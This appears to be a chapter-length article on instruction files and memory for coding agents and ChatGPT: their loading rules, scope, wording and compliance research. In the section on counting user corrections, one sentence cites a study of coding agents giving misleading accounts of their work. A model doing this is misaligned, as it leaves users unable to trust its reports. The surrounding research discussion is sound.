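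### What the tests leave out

All four studies measure whether an agent finishes a well-defined task correctly or quickly. But people often write instruction files so that they don't have to keep stating the same preferences or making the same corrections.

CTXBENCH has little room for such preferences. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so a model rewrote each task using the description, any linked issues and the finished code change. The new version set out the expected behaviour and, for new features, a precise specification that included the exact wording of any messages. Gloaguen and colleagues told the model not to reveal the solution, and found no leaks when they checked the results. This is sensible for a fair benchmark, but it also means that somebody has already done all the work of specifying the task before the agent starts, so the instruction file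 has little left to add.

As a check, they rewrote the SWE-bench Lite tasks in the same way, which raised GPT-5.2's success rate without a file from 57.0% to 70.8% and Qwen3-30B-Coder's from 30.3% to 46.9%. Adding a generated file changed the rates by between −4 and +2 points. Clearer task descriptions therefore had several times the effect of the file, although a description written by a model that has seen the answer may be more helpful than one a user could write.

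The most informative test would pair a short, ordinary request with a file in which developers had recorded their preferences. SWE-bench Lite had the original requests but no developers' files. CTXBENCH included such files, but its requests had been rewritten. Lulla and colleagues also used task descriptions that a model wrote from the finished change. Khatri came closest by combining developers' files with the original pull request descriptions, but people write those after making the change, whereas the developers in the logged sessions usually worked out what they wanted as they went along.

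The tests also miss much of what users complain about. An agent that fixes the bug still passes if it leaves debug files behind or adds an unwanted dependency. In 25 of the 138 CTXBENCH tasks, the researchers relaxed tests that had demanded details the task didn't require, such as a particular error message. That was fair to the agents, but stored preferences are often about such details.

None of these experiments included a user who could correct the agent. Each agent received one request and worked until it stopped, so a file that would have prevented two corrections per session could have had the same success rate as one that would have prevented none. Zhou and colleagues did score preferences directly, and they found a gain from a written list of rules. This suggests that stored text can affect the outcomes users care about even if its effect on benchmark success is close to zero.

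### Which content the evidence favours

The evidence best supports specific instructions about how to work on a project. Agents used particular tools when a file named them, and Claude Code ran a slow test suite less often when warned about it. Both instructions are easy to write and hard for an agent to guess. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend limiting a file to requirements like these, such as unusual conventions that the project's README (its introduction for human readers) doesn't cover.

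General overviews of a project have much weaker support. Eight of the 12 developer-written files in CTXBENCH contained one, as did nearly all the generated files from three of the four models, yet agents found the relevant code no faster. Precise directions may work better where the code is in an unexpected place. The refined files from Shepard and Albrecht included lines such as "Trace through subclasses.py for inheritance". The agent solved 31 tasks reliably only with these files. About twice as many of those tasks as expected came from scikit-learn and xarray, two projects with irregular layouts, and fewer than expected came from Django, which has a predictable one. This is weak evidence because there were so few tasks.

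Instructions about testing can be expensive. When Gloaguen and colleagues removed the testing section from generated files, GPT-5.2's costs fell by 21% on CTXBENCH and 16% on SWE-bench Lite, with no significant change in success. A team may still want the extra tests, but a line that names the right test for each part of the code, or warns about a slow test, seems a better use of space than a general request to test thoroughly.

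*Lessons Outlive Their Failures* (2026) cites a study in which explicit prohibitions were the only individual rules that improved performance. In that study, randomly chosen rules did about as well as rules people selected, which suggests that people aren't very good at predicting which rules will help.

Instruction files can't prevent every failure. Khatri examined runs that failed only a few tests and concluded that the agents lacked programming skill, not knowledge of the project. In one case, an agent understood a validation rule but connected the check incorrectly. Another case is less clear, because the project needed a login token to be refreshed before it expired and the agent wrote code that retried after a failure. Khatri counts this as a poor design choice, but a developer who knew the project's approach could have settled it with one line in the file.

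### Counting the user's corrections

No known study measures users' effort with and without an instruction file. Researchers have measured users' effort for other purposes, so methods for doing so exist.

In a live experiment reported in *Wink* (2026), a system that steps in when a coding agent misbehaves reduced engineers' interventions per session by 4.2% (p = 0.014). *Reasoning effort, not tool access, buys first-try reliability in agentic code generation* (2026) counted the follow-up prompts needed to correct an agent's work. Over 18 runs at each setting, Claude Opus 4.7 needed 16 corrective prompts at high reasoning effort and 3 at the next level up. Either measure would also work in an experiment that varied the instruction file.

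A count of corrections would still count a quick reminder the same as a long dispute. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that users needed a median of three messages to deal with an agent's misleading account of its work, and nine or more in the worst tenth of cases. Reminding an agent to delete debug files should take fewer messages, but the spread suggests that researchers should record the length of each exchange as well as the number of corrections.

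They would also need to separate the kinds of objection. Baumann and colleagues distinguish corrections, in which the user supplies missing information or changes the approach, from rejections of the work and reports of broken code. An instruction file should mainly reduce corrections, and a total that included reports of broken code could hide that effect.

Comparing existing logs from projects with and without a file wouldn't isolate the file's effect, because developers who write instruction files may be more demanding, or may have written them after a run of bad sessions. Hiding the file from the AI in randomly chosen sessions would avoid this problem. The developers would have to agree to this, accept some extra corrections, and make requests as they normally do, without adding what they thought the missing file would have supplied.

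## Choosing where an instruction lives

In most of the benchmark experiments, the agent received a whole instruction file in every session. Developers and users can also store an instruction so that it loads only for one company, person or project, or only for work on certain files. Each storage place has a reach, the set of tasks into which the software loads its text, and each instruction has a scope, the set of tasks its author means it to cover. The aim is to store an instruction in a place whose reach is close to its scope, which takes some knowledge of how each product loads stored text.

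### Where stored text enters the model's input

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes how OpenAI's coding agent assembles the input for a new session. Every part has a role that indicates how much weight the model should give it. The system role ranks highest, followed by developer, user and assistant. The parts come in this order:

1. A system message that OpenAI's server controls, the list of tools, and the built-in instructions for the chosen model.
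2. A developer message about file permissions and network access.
3. An optional developer message with text from the user's configuration file.
4. A user message with the stored user instructions, the more specific ones later.
5. A user message naming the current folder, followed by the request itself.

The stored instructions in the fourth position have the same role as a typed request. Claude Code works similarly, delivering the contents of CLAUDE.md as a user message after the system prompt, according to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*. Users can append text to the system prompt, but they have to pass it again at every launch, so Anthropic recommends this for scripts and not for everyday use.

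Codex resends the whole conversation each time it calls the model, so a session with 50 calls sends the instruction file 50 times. Caching reduces the repeated computation, because OpenAI's servers can reuse earlier results as long as the beginning of the input stays exactly the same. To keep the cache usable when a setting changes, Codex usually adds a message at the end instead of editing earlier ones. Stored text near the beginning therefore takes less computation to resend than its length suggests, but it still takes up room in the context window.

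### What coding agents load, and when

Claude Code looks for instruction files in several places. A company's IT department can install a CLAUDE.md on every machine, a user can keep one in their home folder for all their projects, and a team can share one inside a project. CLAUDE.local.md holds one person's preferences for one project, and that person keeps it out of the shared copy. The software joins all the files it finds, with the broadest first, and loads them in full however long they are. Anthropic advises keeping each file under 200 lines because agents follow longer ones less closely, though this is a rule of thumb rather than a measured threshold. Splitting a long file into imported parts makes it tidier but doesn't reduce the context used, because the imports also load at the start.

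Claude Code loads the CLAUDE.md files in the folder where the user launches it and in every folder above it. It loads a CLAUDE.md in a lower folder only when the agent reads a file there. A team can also write separate rules with path patterns. A rule with the pattern `src/api/**/*.ts` loads when the agent reads a TypeScript file anywhere under `src/api`. For longer procedures, Anthropic recommends skills, stored instructions that load only when a user calls for them or the model selects them as relevant.

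Claude Code also writes its own notes as it works, a feature Anthropic calls auto memory. At the start of a session, it loads the first 200 lines or 25 KB of the main notes file, whichever is shorter, and it opens the more detailed files when it needs them. The notes apply to one project on one machine. They are plain text, so the user can read, edit or delete them.

OpenAI's *Custom instructions with AGENTS.md* describes a similar arrangement for Codex, but Codex treats folders differently. It reads a global file from the user's home folder and then at most one file per folder, from the top of the project down to the folder where the user started it. So if somebody starts Codex at the top of a project, it doesn't load the AGENTS.md in `services/payments`, whereas Claude Code would load a CLAUDE.md there as soon as the agent read a file in that folder. Codex also builds its instructions once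 per run, so an edit takes effect only after a restart.

The default size limit for instruction files in Codex is 32 KiB, or roughly 5,000 words. OpenAI's guide applies this limit to all the files combined, while OpenAI's *Advanced Configuration* describes it as the amount Codex reads from each file. A team that keeps the combined text below 32 KiB stays within the limit under either description.

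GitHub Copilot has personal, repository and organization instructions. As GitHub explains, personal instructions apply only to one user's chats on the GitHub website. Repository instructions can cover the whole project or only files that match a path, and Copilot sends them with every chat message without displaying them. Organization instructions apply to all members of an organization, and only owners of organizations with a business or enterprise subscription can set them.

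Copilot's features don't all load the same instructions. GitHub says organization instructions work only in chat on its website, in code review and in its cloud agent. But according to Microsoft's *Customize GitHub Copilot responses using instruction files*, the code editor Visual Studio Code detects them too. An administrator who depends on such an instruction should test it in every program their staff use.

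### What ChatGPT loads

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions* gives a limit of 1,500 characters on the Free and Go plans, enough for 25 instructions of 60 characters each, and 5,000 on the others. An earlier version of the page gave 1,500 for everyone, so anyone planning around a limit should check the current page. People who open a shared link to a chat can't see the user's instructions. OpenAI tells developers who want a similar effect through its API to use a system message.

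Memory in ChatGPT is less predictable. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, it can draw on past chats, saved memories, custom instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. ChatGPT selects what seems relevant to a response and doesn't search the user's history every time. The chat history it can draw on has no separate storage limit. Users can correct or delete individual entries and view a summary, but the summary leaves some things out, and the list of sources below a response may also be incomplete.

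OpenAI's *How does “Reference saved memories” work?* recommends saved memories over chat history for anything ChatGPT should always keep in mind. A saved memory is an explicit entry that persists even if the user deletes the chat it came from. Custom instructions seem safer for guidance on how to respond, because the user writes the exact words and they apply to every chat.

| Carrier | When it loads | Size limit | Who can edit it | Reach |
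|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project CLAUDE.md in Claude Code | At launch, or when the agent reads a file in a lower folder | None; Anthropic advises under 200 lines | Anyone who can edit the project | Everyone's Claude Code sessions on the project |
| Auto memory in Claude Code | At launch, with details on demand | First 200 lines or 25 KB of the main file | The user and the agent | One project on one machine |
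| Project AGENTS.md in Codex | Once per run | 32 KiB by default | Anyone who can edit the project | Runs started in the file's folder or below it |
| Repository instructions in Copilot | With every chat message | None in code review since June 2026 | Anyone who can edit the project | The project, or files matching a path |
| Organization instructions in Copilot | With members' requests, in some features | Not specified | Organization owners | All members |
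| Custom instructions in ChatGPT | In every chat | 1,500 or 5,000 characters, depending on the plan | The user | All of one user's chats |
| Memory in ChatGPT | When the software finds it relevant | None for chat history | The user and the software | One user's regular chats, or a single project |

### Which mechanisms projects use

Galster and colleagues found at least one configuration file for a coding agent in 2,853 of the repositories they scanned. They identified eight mechanisms from the documentation of five products and counted how many of the 2,853 repositories used each one.

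| Mechanism | What it does | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Project instruction files | Supply text in each session | 2,586 (90.6%) |
| Settings | Control how the tool behaves in the project | 290 (10.2%) |
| Rules | Give the agent system-level instructions | 238 (8.3%) |
| Commands | Let a user trigger a stored prompt by name | 169 (5.9%) |
| Skills | Hold knowledge and procedures that load on demand | 158 (5.5%) |
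| Subagents | Define helper agents with their own context windows | 131 (4.6%) |
| MCP servers | Connect the agent to outside tools and data | 75 (2.6%) |
| Hooks | Run scripts at fixed points in the agent's work | 42 (1.5%) |

Instruction files are the most common mechanism, and often the only one in a project. Even the skills were mostly plain text, with 514 of 601 including no scripts, reference documents or other resources. Galster and colleagues suggest that the other mechanisms are less common because they are too new and take more effort to set up. That seems plausible, but we can't tell from the counts whether the projects would have benefited from using them.

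The counts leave out anything people enter on a settings page, and the product descriptions are already partly out of date. For example, Galster and colleagues list no rules mechanism for Claude Code, but Anthropic now documents a folder for path-scoped rules. The presence of a file also doesn't prove that anyone uses the agent, although 72.1% of the projects also had code changes signed by an AI tool.

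Some teams need the same instructions to work in several products. Claude Code reads CLAUDE.md and not AGENTS.md, while Codex by default reads AGENTS.md and not CLAUDE.md. Developers kept more than one type of instruction file in 594 repositories, and Galster and colleagues counted 301 references from a CLAUDE.md that did little more than point to an AGENTS.md. Anthropic also recommends this approach, with a CLAUDE.md that imports AGENTS.md. The team then maintains only one text and can add lines for Claude Code below the import.

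### Matching scope to reach

A sensible rule is to put an instruction in the place with the smallest reach that still covers every task it applies to. If the reach is too small, the user has to keep making corrections in the tasks it misses. If the reach is too large, the instruction takes up context in tasks that don't need it, and the agent may apply it where it does harm.

Suppose a rule about one folder comes up in 5 of every 100 sessions on a project. With the values from the worked example, the break-even formula gives a net loss of about 4.5 minutes over those 100 sessions if the rule is in the main project file. A path-scoped version with the same wording and compliance rate, loaded only in the five relevant sessions, saves about 3 minutes overall. The calculation overstates that saving because it counts the ongoing time spent on the rule only in sessions that load it, but somebody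 has to keep the rule up to date wherever it is.

Often no available place for an instruction covers exactly the cases it is meant for. The author can then choose the next broader one and state the scope in the instruction itself, as in "In letters to this client, write formally." The software loads the instruction in all the cases that place covers, and the model has to work out when it applies. This is less reliable than a path pattern, but it works for scopes that aren't tied to files.

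Privacy also limits the choice. An open-source project's instruction file is public, so a client's name or an internal web address may have to go somewhere private, even if the whole team would benefit from having it.

### Sorting six instructions

For example, a developer in Lisbon who uses Claude Code on a team project and ChatGPT for letters to clients might have six instructions to place.

"Reply in Portuguese" applies to all of this person's work and to nobody else's. It belongs in both ChatGPT's custom instructions and the CLAUDE.md in their home folder, because neither product loads the other's settings. If they put it in the shared project file, colleagues abroad would get replies in Portuguese. If they put it in the private file for one project, they would have to repeat it in the next. In a company where everyone works in Portuguese, it could go at company level. GitHub gives this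 instruction as an example of both a personal and an organization instruction.

The instruction "Run `npm test` before committing" should go in the project's CLAUDE.md. If it were in the home folder, it would also apply to projects that use a different test command, and the agent would waste steps trying to run the wrong one. Saving the instruction too narrowly is an easier mistake to make. If the developer just asks Claude Code to remember it, Claude Code saves it to auto memory, where it helps only one person on one machine. To share it with the team, the developer has to ask Claude Code to put it in CLAUDE.md. OpenAI's *Customization* recommends the same division for Codex, with personal communication style in the global file and team rules in the repository.

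The tone for one client is harder to place. ChatGPT's project-only memory setting keeps the chats in one project separate from all others, but the software still selects what to recall from that project. A custom instruction that names the client is probably more dependable. If the instruction left out the name, the developer would get formal prose in every chat, including quick questions about dinner. If they mention the tone only in the chat about the first letter, they may have to explain it again for the second.

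An instruction like "We release on Friday, so don't start any refactoring" should stay in the requests themselves. OpenAI advises users not to save one-off details that won't matter later. Typing the sentence in five sessions at 15 seconds each takes 75 seconds. A stored version would still discourage the agent from refactoring the following week, and a single three-minute correction would take longer than all that typing. The developer does have to include the sentence in every session, because if they mention it only on Monday, the agent may well start refactoring on Wednesday.

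For the folder rule, such as "Store amounts of money as whole cents" in `src/billing`, a path-scoped rule fits best. The same instruction in the main file could lead the agent to change amounts in reports that need decimals. The pattern `src/billing/*.ts` covers only the files directly inside the folder, so the rule needs `src/billing/**/*.ts` to cover subfolders too. Colleagues who start Codex from the top of the project won't get an AGENTS.md from that folder, so the team should add a line naming the folder to the top-level file.

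The company policy "Never push directly to the main branch" should go in the company-wide file that the IT department installs. In a developer's own file, it would cover only that developer's sessions. In the project file, it would cover only that project, and anyone who can edit the project could delete it. However, the company-wide file applies to every repository on the machine, including throwaway prototypes where pushing to the main branch is harmless. Individual users can't exclude it, so the company should reserve it for policies that have no exceptions. If the company needs to block the action outright, Anthropic recommends permission settings, which the software enforces regardless of what the model does.

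### Reach multiplies errors as well as savings

A written rule saved 7.8 seconds per session in the worked example. For a company with 1,000 developers who each run one session a day, that is 130 minutes a day. But suppose the rule also makes the agent do something unwanted in one session out of 20, and each fix takes eight minutes. The company then spends 400 minutes a day on fixes. Each developer sees the problem about once a month and may not think it worth reporting.

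Savings and errors both grow with the number of users, so more users alone don't make a good rule bad. In this example, the two cancel out at about one misapplication in 62 sessions, whether the company has ten developers or 10,000. But a larger group usually does more varied work, so a rule that suited its author fits a smaller share of the sessions. GitHub warns that instructions about style or level of detail may work in a small repository but cause problems in a large and diverse one. One of its examples limits every answer to 1,000 characters. Three people who ask similar questions might like that limit, but in a group of 300, every day somebody will need a longer answer.

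Errors also last longer when the people affected can't edit the text. Users can delete their own custom instructions in a minute, but a developer who dislikes the effect of a company-wide instruction has to identify it as the cause, find out who maintains it and persuade them to change it. System prompts reach the most people, and users generally can't remove lines from them.

An instruction's reach can grow without anyone editing it. In July 2026, GitHub (2026) announced that Copilot's code review now also reads CLAUDE.md and GEMINI.md, so rules that a team had written for one company's agent began to affect reviews by another's. A month earlier, GitHub (2026) had stopped code review from cutting off Copilot's own instruction files at 4,000 characters, so rules past that point could now take effect. GitHub had already made code review skip path-specific files that don't state which paths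 they apply to (*Copilot code review*, 2025), so whoever writes such a file has to set its scope explicitly.

It therefore makes sense to try an instruction on a small scale first. A developer can keep a new rule in their private project file for a couple of weeks and move it to the shared file if it works. Copilot's code review makes this easy for a whole team, because it reads instructions from the branch that contains the proposed changes. The team can edit a rule on that branch and see how it affects the review before the new version reaches anyone else's work.

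## Writing an instruction that will serve later tasks

Wherever an author stores an instruction, they write it for tasks they can't yet see. Someone who types "make it shorter" has the text in front of them and can correct the next version if it's too short. A stored instruction has to work without a specific text to refer to, and often without its author there to correct the result, because teams share files and agents seldom stop to ask questions.

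Someone writing a standing instruction usually has in mind the one case that annoyed them. "Don't leave `debug_parser.py` behind" fits that case so closely that it may never apply again. "Delete every file you create" would also have prevented the annoyance, but it would require the agent to delete the files for any new feature it builds. To find a wording between these two, the writer has to imagine cases that differ from the one they remember.

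### Commands, descriptions and goals

"Run the tests before committing" is a command. It specifies what to do and when, so an agent can follow it and a person can check afterwards that it did. In unforeseen cases, it still clearly requires running the tests, which may be the wrong thing to do. An agent that has only corrected a typo in the README may spend 20 minutes running a test suite that the change can't affect. The command also doesn't settle whether to commit if a test was already failing before the agent started.

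The instruction "Use print for messages" may only be a description of the existing code. Its author, or a model that drafted the file, may have noticed that the code prints its messages and written this down as an order. The agent can't tell whether the team chose print or never got around to anything better. If somebody later asks for a background service, whose printed output nobody sees, an agent that treats the sentence as a requirement will use print there too. "The existing scripts use print for messages" would be safer, because the agent could match the surrounding code and still use another method elsewhere. Descriptions can become false as the code changes, though.

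An instruction can state a goal and its reason, such as "Make failures visible to whoever runs the script, because we restart failed jobs by hand." This covers the background service, since the agent can work out that nobody would see printed output there. But it relies on the agent's judgement, so two sessions may choose different methods, and a reviewer has no single method to check for. A reason can also give the agent grounds for an exception the author didn't want. If the instruction is to run the tests "to keep the main branch working", an agent on a side branch might skip them.

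For most purposes, a command followed by its reason seems the best compromise. One project that Jiang and Nam examined includes the line "Do not run test-teardown even if tests are successful", and the developer adds that they will do this themselves or ask for it. This gives the agent a clear prohibition, resolves the most likely doubt about it, and specifies when it no longer applies.

No known experiment compares how agents handle these kinds of sentence in unforeseen cases, so this advice rests on what each wording leaves open. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026) summarises a related experiment in which models had to follow formatting rules while working on other problems. Compliance with prohibitions hardly fell, while compliance with requirements due at the end of the answer fell by up to 50%. "Remove debug files before stopping" is also due at the end, though of a coding session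 rather than a single answer.

### Rewriting one instruction

The line about print can be improved by adding the behaviour, scope, exception and reason one at a time.

| What the author adds | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | Use print for messages. |
| Behaviour | Report progress and errors with `print()`, not the logging module. |
| Scope | In `scripts/`, report progress and errors with `print()`, not the logging module. |
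| Exception | In `scripts/`, report progress and errors with `print()`, not the logging module. If another program reads a script's output, print to standard error instead. |
| Reason | In `scripts/`, report progress and errors with `print()`, not the logging module, because the people who run these scripts watch the terminal and don't open log files. If another program reads a script's output, print to standard error instead. |

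"Messages" could have meant emails or chat notifications, so the author first names the kinds of message and the method to avoid. The scope excludes the background service. The exception covers scripts that produce data for another program, because a progress report in the middle of the data would make that program fail. Standard error is a separate output channel, so progress reports sent there stay out of the data.

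Including the reason for an instruction helps with cases the author didn't list. Suppose somebody asks for a script that runs at three in the morning. The script belongs in `scripts/` and no other program reads its output, so on a literal reading the agent should print. But nobody will be watching the terminal then, and an agent that considers the reason may also write to a log file, or ask the user.

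The final version has 39 words, up from four. The extra length is worthwhile for a rule that has already caused trouble, but "Run `npm test` before committing" may never need a second sentence. If the author stores the print rule with a path pattern, the software limits where the rule applies, and the author can cut the first two words. The author can also leave out an exception until it comes up, unless the first mistake would do serious damage.

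Some faults are much smaller than a missing scope. *Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai, Li and colleagues, 2025) quotes an edit that changed `pnpm setup` to `pnpm run setup`. The JavaScript package manager pnpm has a built-in `setup` command, so the shorter form doesn't run the project's own script. Whoever writes a command should run it once in a terminal before storing it.

### What people write

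Jiang and Nam sorted the lines of the Cursor rule files in 401 repositories into five themes. They used a language model for most of the sorting, and its labels matched their own fairly well.

| Theme | Example | Share of repositories | Share of lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidelines | "Cache expensive operations." | 89% | 33% |
| Project information | "No need for 'postcss-import' or 'autoprefixer' anymore" | 85% | 35% |
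| Conventions | "Favor the use of functional components over class components." | 84% | 15% |
| Directives to the model | "Avoid unnecessary verbosity and tangential remarks." | 50% | 8% |
| Examples | A link to a model pull request | 50% | 9% |

The figures for examples are too low because Jiang and Nam removed all code blocks before sorting the lines. Descriptions of what the software and its parts do make up 26% of all lines, more than any other topic. Many of the guidelines are general advice, such as "Maintain module separation of concerns", which Jiang and Nam say any experienced developer already knows. A capable model presumably knows it too, so the line helps little in later tasks.

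Developers also seem to write less when the code itself contains more information. JavaScript projects averaged 92 lines of guidelines, compared with 50 for projects in TypeScript, a version of JavaScript in which programmers declare the type of data each part of a program handles. However, there were only 17 JavaScript projects, and they may differ from the TypeScript projects in other ways.

Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues collected 2,303 instruction files for Claude Code, Codex and GitHub Copilot, and classified the content of 332 of them by hand. Testing appeared in 75.9% of these files, details of how to write the code in 70.8%, and architecture in 68.1%. Only 14.8% covered security, and only 14.5% covered performance. They conclude that developers give agents few guardrails in these two areas.

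Security and performance guidelines look much rarer when counted by line than by repository. Jiang and Nam found security guidelines in 34% of their repositories and performance guidelines in 43%, but only 2% and 3% of lines covered these topics. The repository figures are higher because they include any repository with at least one line on the topic in any of its rule files, and repositories had almost five such files on average. The low share of lines may not matter much, because one line that bans building database queries out of user input does more for security than ten that ask for secure code.

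*Rule Taxonomy and Evolution in AI IDEs* (Cai, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the rules developers write with what they consider important. It draws on 7,310 rules from 83 projects built with AI-based code editors, about half of them by a single person, and a survey of 99 developers. Workflow, such as the steps before a commit, was the most common topic, at 9.3% of the rules, but the developers rated it among the least important. They rated system architecture highest, at 4.25 out of 5, though only 2.7% of the rules covered it.

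Cai and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between priorities and practice. Another explanation is that a workflow has many steps that each need a rule, whereas a few sentences can describe an architecture. The ratings for all 25 topics were also close, ranging from 3.61 to 4.25.

Many rules probably record existing habits. Cai and colleagues had a model judge whether each project's code and other files complied with 160 rules, before and after developers added or changed them. Average compliance rose from 49% to 72%. The rise began in the same commit as the edit, so developers may often have changed the code and the rule together. But the files already complied about half the time before the edit, as one would expect if some of the rules described what developers were already doing.

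How people write rules makes this more likely. In the survey, 72% said they have an AI system generate rules and then refine them, and 48% said they add a rule when the AI makes a mistake (respondents could choose more than one answer). Since a generated draft mostly describes the project as it is, the developer has to decide which of its sentences should be binding.

### Six common faults

Programmers use the word "smell" for a sign that something may be wrong with a piece of code, and the term now also covers instruction files. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) catalogued six smells from 14 online articles, then looked for them in the instruction files of 100 popular projects. For four of the smells, a language model flagged possible cases and one of the researchers checked them.

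| Smell | Meaning | Files flagged | Confirmed by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lint leakage | Style rules that an automatic checker could enforce | 62 | 58 |
| Context bloat | 200 lines or more | 42 | Simple count |
| Skill leakage | Instructions for rare tasks that load every time | 35 | 29 |
| Conflicting instructions | Rules that contradict each other | 28 | 16 |
| Init fossilization | No edits since the file was created | 24 | Simple count |
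| Blind references | Links to other documents with no word on when to read them | 16 | 14 |

Dos Santos and colleagues found at least one smell in 91 of the 100 files, but they didn't test whether any of the smells makes agents perform worse. The catalogue shows how often developers depart from common advice, some of which is better founded than the rest.

Contradictions are the clearest fault. In the file for the project inkline, one rule is to put components in `packages/ui/components`, and another, under a different heading, is to create them in `packages/components`. Of the 16 files with confirmed contradictions, 13 also had at least 200 lines. This is unsurprising, because the number of pairs of rules that could clash grows much faster than the number of rules. Forty rules form 780 pairs, and 80 rules form 3,160.

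Skill leakage is also easy to recognise. The file for quickemu, a program for running virtual machines, gives five requirements for adding a new operating system, and the agent loads them even when it is fixing a spelling mistake. They would be just as useful in a skill that loads only when somebody adds an operating system.

Lint leakage is named after linters, programs that check code for errors and style. If a linter already enforces the order of imports, a sentence about it in the instruction file is redundant, and a single command to run the linter could replace a whole section on style. But the model that flagged these cases was given only the instruction file, so some of the projects may have no linter that enforces the rules, in which case the written rules are still useful.

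A file with a single commit could be an unrevised machine draft or a careful one that was right the first time. All 24 projects had changed their code since adding the file, so it would be worth rereading, but a single commit alone doesn't show that anything in it is wrong.

### How many rules an agent can follow

Instruction files tend to grow. Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues inspected 100 later edits to such files and found that 66 added instructions, 32 reworded existing ones and only 19 removed any. Among the projects Cai and colleagues studied, the most common range was 20 to 49 rules, and 47% of projects had 50 or more.

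Suppose an agent follows each rule independently with probability a. It then follows all n rules with probability aⁿ. With a = 0.98 and n = 50, this is about 0.36, so the agent would break at least one rule in about 64% of tasks. To have a 90% chance of following all 50, it would have to follow each one about 99.8% of the time.

The problem is smaller for the user than these figures suggest, because the work of correcting violations depends on their average number, n(1 − a), which is one per task in this example. In addition, n should include only the rules that apply to the task. If ten of the 50 apply, the agent follows all ten in 82% of tasks.

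*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, measured how often five models followed every rule on a list while writing a short essay. Each model wrote 160 essays per list length, and a program checked them against the rules. The last column below shows what the formula predicts for 40 rules if the compliance rate per rule stays the same as with ten.

| Model | 10 rules | 20 rules | 40 rules | 80 rules | Predicted for 40 rules |
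|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.8% | 75.0% | 23.8% | 0.0% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 91.9% | 82.5% | 31.2% | 1.9% | 71.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 85.0% | 59.4% | 11.9% | 0.0% | 52.2% |
| Qwen 35B | 72.5% | 45.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| Qwen 27B | 58.8% | 35.0% | 9.4% | 0.6% | 12.0% |

For four of the five models, the formula predicts much better results than the models achieved. To produce Sonnet 5's results, the rate per rule would have to fall from 99.4% with ten rules to 98.6% with 20 and 96.5% with 40. Lengthening the list probably lowers the rate even more than this, because the longer lists had easier rules on average. Every list contained the same five fairly hard rules, such as an exact closing sentence, and the rest only required or banned particular words. The hard rules therefore made up half of the shortest list but an eighth of the list of 40. Because of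 this, Qwen 27B's close match with the formula may be a coincidence.

Eliav's lists also made the task itself harder. An essay that must include some words, avoid others and stay within a fixed length is difficult to write, even for someone who remembers all the rules. Rules about commit messages, test commands and folder names interfere with each other much less, so 80 isn't necessarily the limit for an instruction file.

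Older models had trouble with much shorter lists. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki et al., 2025) tested ten models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with up to ten compatible instructions. In one set of results, 57.4% of answers followed all of five instructions and 21.3% followed all of ten. If the models had followed each instruction as reliably with ten as with five, 33% of answers would have followed all ten. The models also wrote short Python programs with up to six style rules. With more rules, fewer programs followed all of them, but about the same share of programs worked.

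The formula can also be too pessimistic, because failures may happen together. If an agent ignores its instruction file entirely in 2% of sessions and obeys all of it in the others, its rate for each rule is 98%, but it follows all 50 rules in 98% of sessions, not 36%. In Eliav's experiment, Gemini Flash often failed most of the rules at once when it received 40 or more written as prose or as a table, because its answer contained no essay, only what looked like leftover notes from checking the rules. Contradictory rules also break the assumption of independence, but they make the formula too optimistic, since an agent that follows one has to violate the other.

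How well a model follows rules depends on how often they apply as well as how many there are. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, lists of rules for replacing one word with another in a meaningless text. The model made 95% of the replacements correctly with about 37 or 38 rules. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could handle only 18 or 19 rules at the same accuracy. A long file whose rules seldom apply is probably easier to follow than a shorter one whose rules all apply at once.

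Word replacement is very different from normal work, but tests with more realistic instructions also show many failures. Kutomanov reports that in AgentIF, a 2025 benchmark built from the instructions of real agent applications, the best model followed every constraint in fewer than 30% of cases. Models of that time had particular trouble with complex structures, which is a reason to split up a rule with several nested conditions.

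The effect of adding a rule on compliance with the others can be roughly estimated. Between 20 and 40 rules, Sonnet 5's implied rate fell by about a tenth of a percentage point for each rule added. If the same happened to a coding agent with 30 rules that all applied to a task, another rule would cause about 0.03 extra violations per task. At three minutes per correction, fixing them would take between five and six seconds per task, which is most of the 7.8 seconds that the written rule saved in the worked example.

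This is likely an overestimate for most files, because 30 rules rarely apply at once, and the full list of 29 rules in the diagnostic by Zhou and colleagues worked no worse than a shorter one. Still, it is a reason to look for an old rule to edit before adding a new one. Cai and colleagues identified 32 rule changes that developers made to correct an AI system's mistakes, and 22 of them added a rule.

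## Letting an assistant learn instructions from corrections and past conversations

Many assistants can extract lasting preferences from corrections and past conversations, so the system writes most of the instructions instead of the user. But the system may get a preference wrong, and the user may never see what it stored.

Suppose a project contains code that repeats a failed request, with the comment "Retry once because the legacy proxy closes idle connections." An agent tidying the file keeps the retry but deletes the comment. The developer replies, "Keep the workaround reasons in this project." For this correction to affect a task next month, the system has to detect that it expresses a lasting preference, extract the preference, set its scope, merge it with existing rules, retrieve it for the right task and act on it. Zhou and colleagues, who use almost the same correction as an example,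 built TellOnce, an add-on for coding agents that roughly follows these steps, and tested most of them separately.

### From a correction to a later task

Most messages to an agent apply only to the current task, so the system first has to find the few that should last. The developer will have to repeat the comment about workarounds if the system misses it, and the agent may follow a one-off request for months if the system stores it. Zhou and colleagues tested detection on 192 instructions, consisting of 24 recurring preferences each phrased eight ways. TellOnce accepted 113 of the 120 that should last and rejected all 48 that applied to a single task. The other 24 didn't make clear when they applied, and TellOnce correctly held back on all 24. With Claude Haiku 4.5 doing this job, it held back on only 18. Real corrections are probably harder to classify than these, which the researchers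 had phrased to fit known categories.

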